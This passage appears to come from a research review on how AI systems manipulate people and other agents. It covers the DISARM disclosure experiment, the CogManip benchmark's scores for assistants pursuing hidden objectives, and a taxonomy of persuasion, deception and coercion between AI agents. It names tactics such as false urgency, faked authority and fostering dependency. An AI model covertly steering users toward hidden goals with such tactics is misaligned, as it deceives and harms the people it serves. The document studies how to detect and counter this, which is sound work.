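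Shen and colleagues point out that detectors may do their own task well even if they fail to predict belief change. A good argument can change someone's mind more than a guilt trip does, so even a detector that distinguished the two perfectly might be useless for this prediction. Knowing both the tactics and the size of the belief change still wouldn't tell us what the user thought the model was trying to do.

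Two human annotators agreed more on how strongly the model was pursuing a hidden incentive than on which tactic a reply used. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.80 on the hidden incentive, 0.61 on how manipulative the conversation was, and 0.47 on the tactic. These figures come from only 17 conversations and 98 replies, but they suggest that a definition based on goals may be easier to apply than a list of tactics.

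After the conversation, participants also rated how manipulative the model had been, which they were told meant having a hidden incentive it was trying to push them towards. The paper gives no results for this question. Even with those results, comparing people who noticed the incentive with people who didn't would not isolate the effect of noticing it, because those who noticed may have been harder to persuade from the start. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that randomly assigns which participants are made aware of the incentive.

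### Disclosure as an experiment

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 participants asked an AI agent for advice. The agent always pursued a harmful hidden incentive, using tactics from the PUPPET taxonomy. For 250 participants, the conversation looked like an ordinary chat. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the agent's third reply to warn them that the agent could be manipulative.

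From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be working on them, and the hidden incentive it might serve.

Participants with the interface moved 78% less towards the agent's objective than those without it. They also considered the advice more biased and less actionable, and the agent less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. The disclosures about the agent therefore affected participants' beliefs, which is good evidence that an AI system's influence can depend on what the target doesn't know.

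It is harder to say which piece of knowledge mattered, because participants learned the agent's goal and method together, along with a warning that cast doubt on everything it said. An experiment could separate the effects of goal and method by telling one group only the goal and another only the method. It would also need a group that received the same warning about an honest agent. If that group rejected good advice just as readily, the interface would be making people suspicious without helping them recognise manipulation, much as Main's customers distrusted compliments that may have been sincere.

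The measure may also exaggerate the protection. Participants reported their beliefs on a slider soon after hearing that the agent might be manipulating them, and some may have been reluctant to admit that it had succeeded. A slider would miss any favourable associations that survive a change in stated opinion, as they did in the experiments on flattery.

The researchers' preliminary interviews with 12 people also suggest that disclosure helps less when people can already see what the agent is trying to do. One interviewee had felt the agent pushing but didn't know how until they read the tags. Others recognised the agent's intentions on their own and saw little reason to read the disclosures. The researchers therefore made the agent subtler for the main experiment. The 78% reduction applies to this subtler agent, so disclosure would probably do less against someone like Mike, whose daughter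 already knows what he is doing.

The interface also relied on information that would not be available outside an experiment. Its tags came from the agent's plan, in which the agent chose at most one tactic and one incentive before writing each reply. The researchers had tried to identify the tactics from the text instead, but two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier's labels hardly agreed with theirs.

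### A simulated customer

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human target with a language model. It defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses people's rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among emotional support, unclear rules, public affairs, shopping and life planning. GPT-4o plays a user with a particular personality and weaknesses, and one of 13 models plays an assistant with a primary objective that the user can't see.

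Each conversation lasts four turns. In every turn, the assistant writes its private reasoning and a reply to the user. A second GPT-4o model reads both and scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency, faked authority and encouraging dependency. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. These are among the more capable models tested, but GPT-5.4, which is about as capable, scored lower.

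The private reasoning is useful because the same friendly remark can be sincere or part of a plan, and counting tactics in the replies is not enough to distinguish the two. But the reasoning shows only that the assistant had a purpose it did not mention, which the user might still have guessed from the replies.

Yue and colleagues also score the user's resistance to manipulation, from 0 for a user that gave in completely to 1 for one that stayed fully independent and consciously defended itself. The score therefore combines noticing the influence with resisting it. A user that recognised a guilt trip and gave in anyway, as Janice does, would get a low score, and so would one that noticed nothing.

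Higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance (correlation −0.89). Some less common strategies seemed especially effective. Each extra point for faked authority went with a fall in resistance nearly four times as large as the fall for encouraging dependency. But these results are weaker than they look, because GPT-4o played the user and also provided both scores. It may have scored resistance lower because it had found the conversation manipulative. The correlation also uses averages for each model and type of scenario, which hide the variation between individual conversations. Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the dialogues, but the main results use GPT-4o's scores.

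### Definitions for AI targets

Calling a simulated user unaware raises a problem that human targets don't, since it is unclear what awareness would be in a language model. One can avoid the question by classifying influence according to how it works. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, a paper led by the Cooperative AI Foundation, do this for AI agents that deliberately steer one another:

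- In persuasion, the influencer provides information, arguments or framings that the target uses in its reasoning, and the requested action becomes the one the target prefers.
- In deception, the influencer introduces false information into the premises from which the target reasons.
- In coercion, the influencer threatens or imposes costs, and the target acts to avoid or reduce them.

Defining coercion requires explaining what a cost is to an agent that may not experience harm. Smith and colleagues argue that AI agents have tasks to complete, tools they depend on and performance measures to meet, and that another agent can threaten these. In their tests, current language models were able to influence other AI agents' decisions in all three ways.

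None of the definitions requires the target to be unaware of the influencer's goal, and manipulation is not a separate category. This makes the scheme practical, because a grader can check an agent's statements against the documents in the scenario without examining the target. But it also means an argument from someone open about their interest and a one-sided argument with a hidden motive can both count as persuasion, as long as everything the influencer says is true. In the sale, cases A and B are persuasion, and case C is coercion. Case D is deception if posing as a neutral adviser counts as introducing false information, and otherwise it is also persuasion.

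Separating these cases by what the target knows requires defining what it means for an AI agent to be aware of another agent's goal. A person who is aware of a salesperson's commission can normally both mention it when asked and take it into account when deciding. A language model might have one of these abilities without the other. For example, it could name the influencer's goal correctly but fail to take it into account when choosing.

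### Could a functional test replace awareness?

Smith and colleagues describe costs to an AI agent by what the agent needs to function, without deciding whether it can suffer. One could treat awareness in the same way. The following test is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Stop the conversation just before the target makes its decision, and make several copies of the target with the conversation so far.
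2. Ask one copy an open question about what the other agent wants and how it is trying to get it.
3. Tell another copy what the other agent wants, and let it decide.
4. Let a third copy decide with no added information.
5. Repeat this many times, since language models don't always give the same answer, and compare the results.

Questioning a copy of an AI agent leaves the original unchanged, whereas asking a customer about a commission makes him think of one. The table illustrates the test's four possible outcomes with human examples.

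| | Its choice changes when it learns the goal | Its choice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| It can't report the goal | The influence depended on its ignorance. Example: the customer in case D, deciding whether to ask for the repair records | It was ignorant, but this made no difference. Example: the same customer, deciding which machine to buy |
| It can report the goal | It could work out the goal but wasn't using it. Example: Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers | It knew the goal and acted anyway. Examples: cases A, B and C, and Janice |

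The bottom right cell contains an honest argument, a favour, a threat and a guilt trip, so the test can't identify manipulation by itself. It can only show whether the target was ignorant and whether that ignorance mattered. Case D appears in two cells because the result depends on which decision one examines, as it did with Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of belief.

Each half of the test can mislead. A model that suspects everyone of a hidden motive would name a commission whenever asked, and would be right whenever there was one. The experimenter would therefore have to ask the same question about agents with no hidden goal and check that the answers differ. The question might also lead the model to work out the goal for the first time. A correct answer would then show only what the model could infer, so the test also has to examine the model's choice.

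The second half has the same problem as the test of intention on GPT-4, where an added sentence had effects beyond the intended one. A model may treat any remark about another agent's motives as a hint to refuse. To check for this, the experimenter could tell another copy, in similar words, about a goal that gives it no reason to change its choice. If that copy also refused, the refusals could not be attributed to awareness of the real goal.

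Researchers could first try the idea on people. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, participants wrote down what they thought the agent was trying to achieve before they learned its hidden incentive. After learning it, they rated the agent's advice again, including whether they planned to act on it. The study treated the written answers as exploratory, but researchers could use them with the change in each person's ratings to place participants in the four cells. Unlike copies of an AI agent, these people had already answered the question about the agent's goal when they learned the incentive. Answering it may have affected their ratings, so a separate group would have to skip the question to test for this.
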